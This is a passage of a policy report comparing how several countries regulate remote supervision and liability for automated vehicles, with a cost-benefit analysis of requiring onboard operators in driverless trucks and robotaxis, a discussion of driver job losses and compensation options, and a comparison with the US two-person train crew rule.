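Responsibility for a crash rests on companies. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, then seeks the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act adds penalties for developers and operators, and makes it a crime to give regulators false or incomplete safety information. The person a company nominates to answer for that information can also be prosecuted. Holding a named person accountable for the safety case is probably more useful than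 holding someone accountable for a sudden failure they could not have stopped.

### China's limit of three taxis

China has the clearest numerical limit on oversight. It comes from a trial guide to automated transport services that the Ministry of Transport issued in November 2023, and it applies only to some taxis:

| Service | Where the safety person must be |
|---|---|
| City buses and long-distance passenger services | Aboard |
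| Taxis with conditional or high automation | Aboard |
| Taxis with full automation | May be remote, with at least one person for every three vehicles |
| Ordinary freight | Aboard "in principle" |
| Dangerous goods | Automated transport forbidden |

The remote option is available only in designated areas and with the city government's consent. Safety staff must be trained, hold the usual professional qualification for the service, and be able to handle emergencies, including by taking over the vehicle. The guide sets no response time in seconds.

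China's national classification calls Level 4 automation "high" and Level 5 automation "full". Read literally, the ministry's guide requires a person aboard every Level 4 taxi and allows remote staff only for Level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere but which nobody has built. Chinese cities have nonetheless let companies run Level 4 taxis with nobody inside, probably because the guide is trial guidance and not a statute.

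Companies also report ratios well above three vehicles per person. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it expected to reach 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year. Either cities are applying looser limits, or the companies don't count assistants who answer occasional requests as safety staff. A limit of three adds needless expense when staff only answer requests, and it is still too high when they are supposed to catch a sudden failure.

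China's national guidance calls for a person in the cab of a truck by default, though the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions. It is therefore closer to the Teamsters' position on freight than any rule in Texas or California.

City rules fill some of the gaps. Shenzhen's regulation, in force since August 2022, requires manual controls and a driver in vehicles with conditional or high automation. Fully automated vehicles may have neither, but only in areas that the traffic police have designated. If the vehicle is at fault in a crash, the driver pays, or the owner or manager if there was no driver. Whoever pays can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. A driver in Shenzhen can therefore be liable for a crash that the ADS caused, whereas a British user-in-charge usually would not be.

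Wuhan has had an ordinance since March 2025 and Beijing since April 2025, both with procedures for approving tests and pilot services. Beijing's pilot zone had already moved the safety person in stages from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. Someone in the back seat can help a passenger or press a stop button but can't easily steer, so the safety person's job had changed well before they left the vehicle.

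In July 2026, China was in the process of approving a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, as Huang (2026) reported in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*. Because the standard covers vehicles, it may well leave staffing decisions to the Transport Ministry and the cities.

### Japan's supervisor

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023 under an amendment to its Road Traffic Act. A company needs a permit from the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the local police, and must appoint a supervisor. The supervisor is not legally a driver and may be in the vehicle or at a remote site.

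A remote supervisor needs equipment that provides pictures and sound from the vehicle and its surroundings. If the equipment fails, the supervisor has to stop the service. The law doesn't require the supervisor to steer, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself. The law also doesn't set a national ratio of vehicles to supervisors, so the number each supervisor can handle depends on the service plan that the commission approves.

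Japanese law is unusually specific about who must do what after a crash. The supervisor must immediately notify the police, send staff to the scene and, if someone needs help, call the fire service. The company must appoint those staff in advance. They do the physical work at the scene, and neither they nor the supervisor have to be in the vehicle.

The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, in Fukui prefecture, where small carts run at up to 12 kilometres per hour along a disused railway line. One remote supervisor can oversee three carts. In October 2023 a cart bumped into a stationary bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for several months. The crash showed that remote supervision does not reliably prevent collisions, even at low speed.

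Japanese law makes the party that operates the vehicle for its own benefit liable for injuries, with very narrow exceptions. For a commercial service, that party will usually be the company. As in Germany, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the supervisor made a mistake.

### European and United Nations approval rules

The EU approves vehicles, while its member states decide how they may operate on the road. EU regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area, run between fixed points or park themselves, which includes the kind of hub-to-hub trucking that American developers have tried. But each type gets only small-series approval, limited to 1,500 vehicles a year in the EU, a number Waymo's current fleet would exceed. The Commission told the European Parliament in 2022 that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but in May 2026 the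 German parliament's research service still described the limit as in force.

The EU regulation describes a "remote intervention operator" as an optional part of the developer's safety concept. The operator can switch the ADS on or off, ask the vehicle to stop safely, or confirm a maneuver that a stationary vehicle proposes. After a safety stop, the operator can tell the vehicle to move slowly to a better place. Under the definition, the operator does not drive, and the ADS keeps performing the driving task. The EU sets no ratio of vehicles to operators and leaves civil liability to other laws.

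UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States accept, covers Level 3 systems on motorways and relies on the driver to take over when the system prompts them. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a safety stop, normally at least ten seconds after the prompt. Ten seconds is about long enough for a distracted driver, according to one review, and the stop protects those who take longer. German regulators approved two such systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because of high costs and weak demand.

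In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems that would extend to vehicles without a driver. It relies on a safety case, an audit of how the developer manages safety, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Like the EU rule, it concerns vehicles, so national law would still determine who has to be on duty.

### The systems compared

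| System | Person or company responsible | Where staff may be | Must they be able to steer? | Vehicles per person | Who pays first after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 4 | Technical supervisor | No fixed place, but a crew must reach a defective vehicle | No, except to move a defective vehicle | No fixed limit | Keeper or its insurer |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | In Germany | Yes | 1 | Keeper or its insurer |
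| Britain, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | Not under the act | Left to regulations | Insurer |
| China, fully automated taxis | Remote safety person | Remote, with city consent | Must be able to take over | 3 | Owner or manager, in Shenzhen |
| China, freight | Safety person | Aboard, in principle | Must be able to take over | 1 | Driver, in Shenzhen |
| Japan, Level 4 | Appointed supervisor | Aboard or remote | No | Depends on the permit | Operating company |
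| EU vehicle approval | Optional remote operator | Remote | No | No limit | Left to other laws |

Most of these legal systems make a person or company accountable and reachable, and leave emergency driving to the vehicle. China's guide is the main exception on emergency driving, and Germany requires a remote person to steer only where that person is already the driver. California sets a response time in seconds for emergency calls, but none of these systems sets one for remote staff.

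The number of vehicles one person may oversee depends mostly on the person's job. Someone who drives is limited to one vehicle, while someone who approves maneuvers or answers requests usually has no fixed limit. China's limit of three taxis per remote person falls in between, because its guide expects that person to be ready to take over any of them.

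## What an onboard requirement would cost, and whom it would protect

China's national guidance keeps a safety person in most freight trucks, while Germany allows trucks to run with no one in the cab. On American figures, putting an operator in a truck that already drives as safely as a person would cost more than twice as much as preventing all of its crashes would save. The requirement makes more sense as a temporary precaution or as a way to protect jobs.

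### The break-even test

An onboard requirement pays for itself on safety alone if

*H × s > C*

Here *H* is the cost of crashes per mile with nobody aboard, *s* is the share of that cost that a person aboard prevents, and *C* is the cost per mile of having that person aboard.

Regulators assign a dollar value to preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they value preventing one death at $14.2 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure for analyses in 2025 dollars.

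### A heavy truck

Large trucks traveled 329.6 billion miles in 2024, and crashes involving them killed 5,340 people, according to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026). The deaths alone therefore cost about 23 cents a mile. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) gives an average cost per crash for injuries, damage and traffic delays, which the agency uses to judge its own rules.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Trucks involved in 2024 | Cost per crash | Cost per truck-mile |
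|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5,218 | $15.2 million | 24 cents |
| Injury | 120,724 | $326,810 | 12 cents |
| Damage only | 422,579 | $49,398 | 6 cents |
| Total | | | 42 cents |

Raising FMCSA's crash costs, which are in 2023 dollars, in line with the value of a statistical life brings the total to about 46 cents a mile. A driver costs $1.03 a mile, so the requirement would cost more than it saves even if driverless trucks crashed as often as human-driven ones and the operator prevented every crash. The $1.03 also leaves out the cost of parking the truck while the operator rests, which could add as much as 20 cents a mile.

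A real operator would prevent far fewer than all fatal truck crashes. Black (2026) estimated in the Bloomberg column *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* that truck drivers were probably responsible for crashes that killed about 800 of the 4,100 people who died in crashes with heavier trucks in 2024. An operator may avoid some crashes that other motorists cause, but probably few that begin with an impact on the truck's rear. Those make up 22% of fatal crashes between a large truck and one other vehicle.

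The next table shows what an operator is worth per mile. The 62% column uses the share of contacts, most of them minor, that trained safety drivers prevented in Waymo's 2020 simulations. The 25% column uses an assumed share for a less attentive operator.

| Crash cost compared with human-driven trucks | Operator prevents 25% | Operator prevents 62% | Operator prevents everything |
|---|---|---|---|
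| Half | $0.06 | $0.14 | $0.23 |
| The same | $0.11 | $0.28 | $0.46 |
| Four times | $0.46 | $1.13 | $1.82 |
| Ten times | $1.14 | $2.83 | $4.56 |

The operator is worth more than $1.03 only if the truck is very dangerous. A well-trained operator would justify the expense on a truck with four times the crash cost of a human-driven one, but that truck would still be about one and a half times as dangerous as an ordinary truck. In general, an operator who only just justifies the expense must prevent about 70% of the harm to make the truck as safe as one with a human driver. If the operator can't do that, a regulator should take the truck off the road instead of requiring an operator.

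A trucking company has less reason than the public to pay for an operator. According to ATRI, liability and cargo premiums average 10.6 cents a mile, and even with the losses that larger fleets pay themselves, companies probably bear well under the full 46 cents. That is a good argument for regulating the trucks, but it doesn't justify this rule, because the test already includes the harm to everyone.

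### A robotaxi

Traffic crashes of all kinds killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). If each death is valued at $14.2 million, deaths cost 17 cents a mile. Another 2.42 million people were hurt over 3.29 trillion miles. If an injury costs about $260,000, roughly what FMCSA's truck figures imply, injuries add 19 cents. The total of 36 cents a mile is far below a taxi driver's wages of $1.39 a mile.

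City streets have many more injury crashes per mile than the national average. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If each of those crashes cost as much as a truck injury crash, the total would be about $1.33 a mile. That is certainly too high, since trucks hit harder and many of the city injuries are minor. At that figure, an operator could be worth the wage in a robotaxi twice as dangerous as a human driver, while a truck would have to be nearly four times as dangerous.

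Waymo's own record of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles gives a much lower figure by the same method, 24 cents of harm per mile. Treating all three of its most serious crashes as fatal would add 18 cents. An operator who prevented a quarter of the combined harm would be worth about 10 cents a mile.

### Dangerous loads and first deployments

Averages may understate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a truck carries a load that could kill 50 people, at a cost of $710 million. If the truck otherwise crashes as often as a human-driven one and the operator prevents a quarter of the harm, the requirement breaks even if such a disaster would happen once every 194 million miles without the operator. Large trucks are in a fatal crash about once every 63 million miles, so nearly one fatal crash in three would have to kill 50 people, a rate that no ordinary cargo and few hazardous ones would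 approach.

A rule limited to hazardous loads is easier to justify than this one. The person on board can also reduce the harm after a crash, which may raise *s*. Some of these jobs need a worker at the destination anyway, for example to unload a fuel tanker at a gas station, and that worker may as well ride along. The rule would apply to relatively few trucks, which would limit its total cost if it turned out to be a mistake.

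Early deployment is the other case where the requirement can pass. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a two-in-three chance that a new truck has half the human crash cost and a one-in-three chance that it has ten times as much. The expected crash cost is then $1.67 a mile. An operator who prevents 62% of it saves $1.04 a mile, just over the cost of employing one.

That uncertainty shouldn't last long. Over two million miles, a truck ten times as dangerous as a human-driven one would have about seven injury crashes with nobody aboard, and about three even with the trained operator. A truck with half the injury crash rate of human-driven trucks would probably have none over the same distance.

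A permanent rule would also cost far more than a temporary one. An operator for the 500,000 supervised miles that California requires of a truck developer costs about $514,000, a small fraction of the value of one life. There will be 170,000 self-driving trucks by 2035, about 15% of the market, according to a forecast commissioned by Aurora and reported in ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026). Putting an operator in each would cost about $15 billion a year at today's average mileage. To justify that cost, the operators would have to prevent about 1,060 deaths a year, but at human crash rates, crashes involving these trucks would kill only about 237 people a year.

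### The cost of delay

An automated truck with an operator aboard costs more than a conventional one, so few companies would buy it, and human drivers would still haul most freight. If driverless trucks are safer, the requirement would lead to some crash deaths that they would have prevented.

For the fleet of 170,000 trucks, halving the death rate would save about 118 lives a year. If the trucks turned out to be 50% more dangerous than human drivers, a year's delay would save the same number. Driverless trucks have not yet driven far enough to show which is closer to the truth. The benefit of having no one in the cab is more certain. Truck occupants made up 920 of the 5,340 deaths in 2024, so even with no improvement in the driving, the fleet would avoid up to 41 deaths a year.

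The evidence that an onboard requirement could lead to more serious crashes is stronger for robotaxis. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same miles. If the cost of operators had kept those cars off the road and people had driven all those miles instead, there would have been about 55 more such crashes. The actual increase would probably have been smaller, since nobody would have driven the empty miles between passengers and some riders would have taken a bus.

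Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the general argument against delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across the hundreds of futures they modeled, allowing the cars earlier nearly always saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million over about 30 years. The cars start saving lives sooner, and in the model their experience on the road also helps developers improve them.

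The conclusion depends on that improvement. If the software stops getting better, or if developers can learn as much from simulation and supervised driving, waiting does less harm. A 10% advantage is also nearly impossible to prove in advance, so a policy of allowing cars at that point might admit cars that are worse than human drivers. Philip Koopman has objected that fewer deaths overall isn't enough if the technology shifts risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians. A bad crash can also set the technology back, as Cruise's did.

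An onboard requirement differs from the waiting that Kalra and Groves studied, because the vehicles still gather experience on public roads. It leads to avoidable deaths mainly by raising the price per mile, which keeps the fleet small. A short requirement on a small test fleet therefore reduces the safety benefit very little, while a permanent one could eliminate most of it.

### How many jobs are at stake

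ABC7 reported that Teamsters California described its campaign against the state's truck rules as a "fight for good jobs and safety on our roads". Jobs should be considered separately from safety, because a requirement that isn't justified on safety grounds could still be worth having for the jobs it provides.

The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that automation put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk. About 83,000 were relatively well-paid jobs hauling parcels and partial loads between terminals. The other 211,000 were mostly in the truckload sector, where pay was lower and turnover was high. He expected new local driving jobs to appear as highway driving became automated, but warned that many would be poorly paid.

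In a 2022 paper, Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav counted hours of work instead of jobs, assuming that people would still drive trucks between cities and highway hubs. Automation would affect about 10% of long-haul drivers' hours if it were restricted to the southern states, and up to 94% if the trucks could run everywhere in all weather. They also found that extra local driving was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul hours, contrary to what developers had claimed.

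The Aurora-commissioned forecast implies that the number of drivers replaced would be similar to Viscelli's estimate. Its 170,000 trucks would do the work of 170,000 drivers if each covers the average mileage, or 340,000 if each covers twice that.

Driving jobs can disappear without layoffs, because many drivers retire or leave each year. In a 2021 study for the Transportation Department, Robert Waschik and colleagues projected layoffs only under the fastest of three adoption scenarios, peaking at less than 2% of long-haul drivers a year. That is reassuring about the speed of the change, but less so for a 55-year-old who has driven a truck all their working life. Layoff projections also reveal little about pay, which could stagnate well before anyone loses a job.

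Robotaxis have so far done a modest amount of ride-hail work. A driver who completes two trips an hour for eight hours provides 16 rides a day. At that rate, Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California equal the work of about 3,200 full-time drivers, in a state where several hundred thousand people drive for the apps, mostly part-time. Waymo's rides are concentrated in a few cities, so the effect on drivers in San Francisco may be much larger than the statewide figures suggest.

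There is little careful evidence on how drivers' earnings have changed in those cities. Earnings also depend on fares, the number of people driving and the share the app takes, so a fall after Waymo's arrival would not by itself show that Waymo caused it. Uber's arrival is a rough precedent. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found in 2018 that it cut the earnings of employed taxi drivers in American cities by about 10%, without reducing the number of these drivers. Robotaxis could do more harm, because Uber also created new work for drivers.

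### Other ways to protect drivers

An onboard requirement costs about $88,400 a year in pay and benefits for each truck driver's job it protects. The same money could help the driver in other ways, some of which would end when the driver retires or finds other work. The estimates below use the forecast fleet of 170,000 trucks at double the usual mileage.

| Measure | What it could provide | Main weakness |
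|---|---|---|
| Onboard requirement | A job for as long as the rule lasts, at $88,400 a year | Removes most of the reason to automate |
| Severance | A year's pay and benefits, for one payment of $88,400 | Misses contractors unless the law includes them |
| Retraining grants | Tuition and living costs during a course | Mixed results |
| Levy of 5 cents a mile | About $1.5 billion a year | Reaches drivers only if the law says so |
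| Phased entry | Time for older drivers to retire | Delays any safety benefit |
| New remote jobs | About 16,000 jobs, at one worker per 15 moving trucks | Replaces about 5% of the driving jobs |

Each year, the levy would cover a year's compensation for about 16,500 drivers. It would take 5 cents of the roughly 33 cents a mile that the owner of a driverless truck saves, so automation would remain worthwhile. A $1 charge on each Waymo ride in California would raise about $19 million a year, or $5,800 for each of the 3,200 full-time jobs.

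New South Wales in Australia introduced a charge of this kind in 2018, adding a dollar to taxi and ride-hail trips to compensate the taxi industry for the arrival of Uber. The money went to people who held taxi licenses, but many drivers only rented one. A levy on driverless vehicles could repeat that mistake by compensating trucking companies instead of drivers.

Retraining is the hardest measure to judge. A 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by imports, found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. But in 2018 Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases had gone to more and less lenient investigators, and found that those approved for the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's method accounts better for differences between those who get help and those who don't, but results for factory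 workers in their forties may not apply to long-haul drivers.

Workers can also bargain over the terms of automation. In 1960 the West Coast longshore union let employers introduce new machinery in return for a guarantee against layoffs and a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and a minimum income. That agreement covered a fixed list of registered dockworkers with a strong union. Most long-haul truckload drivers have no union, and ride-hail drivers are mostly contractors, so a legislature would probably have to set equivalent terms for them.

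Remote work and jobs at truck terminals will help some drivers, particularly those who want to sleep at home. But a control room near Dallas won't help a driver in rural Ohio, and the company might not hire former truckers.

### The two-person train crew

Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), most American trains must already carry at least two crew members, usually a conductor and an engineer who drives. The rule sets tighter limits on one-person operation for trains carrying the most dangerous materials.

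The agency said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. It estimated the cost at only $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, devices that stop a train when a lone engineer fails to respond. The estimate leaves out the wages of second crew members whom railroads might otherwise have cut. Without figures for the benefits or those wages, a break-even test like the one for trucks was impossible.

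The agency's evidence of risk was the use of trains nearly three miles long and a rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. Most trains had two people aboard throughout that period, so the increase is weak evidence that a second person prevents such accidents. The practical arguments are better, because a second person can set hand brakes, help clear a blocked crossing for an ambulance and respond to a chemical leak, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

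FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* recounts the rule's difficult history. The agency proposed a version in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, citing an industry-funded study that found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. A court threw out the withdrawal, and the Biden administration revived the proposal in 2022. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the final rule by two votes to one.

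The majority held that Congress had given the agency discretion to decide when a safety rule was necessary, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The majority gave little weight to the agency's omission of labor costs, partly because railroads can apply to run one-person trains. The dissenting judge thought the agency had shown no link between crew size and accidents and had wrongly ignored those costs. A similar rule for trucks might be harder to defend because the law on truck safety rules requires the Transportation Department to consider costs and benefits.

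The Trump administration defended the crew rule in court. The engineers' union, BLET, now wants Congress to make the rule permanent and to specify a certified engineer and a certified conductor. A Republican bill from September 2025, reported in Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025), would repeal the rule. It was still in the federal code in mid-August 2026, according to eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

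The parallel between freight trains and trucks is weaker than the unions might like. A freight train typically carries thousands of tons and a truck about 20, so one more person's wage adds far less to the cost per ton on a train. The conductor also backs up a human engineer and has regular work to do, while an operator in a driverless truck would mostly watch it drive itself.

The rule's exceptions may be its most useful feature for trucking. A large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must submit a risk assessment showing that the operation will be at least as safe as with two. Workers and the public can comment before the agency decides, and the railroad must then report on safety every year. A truck rule built this way would require an operator by default but let a developer remove the operator by showing that the truck would be at least as safe without one.
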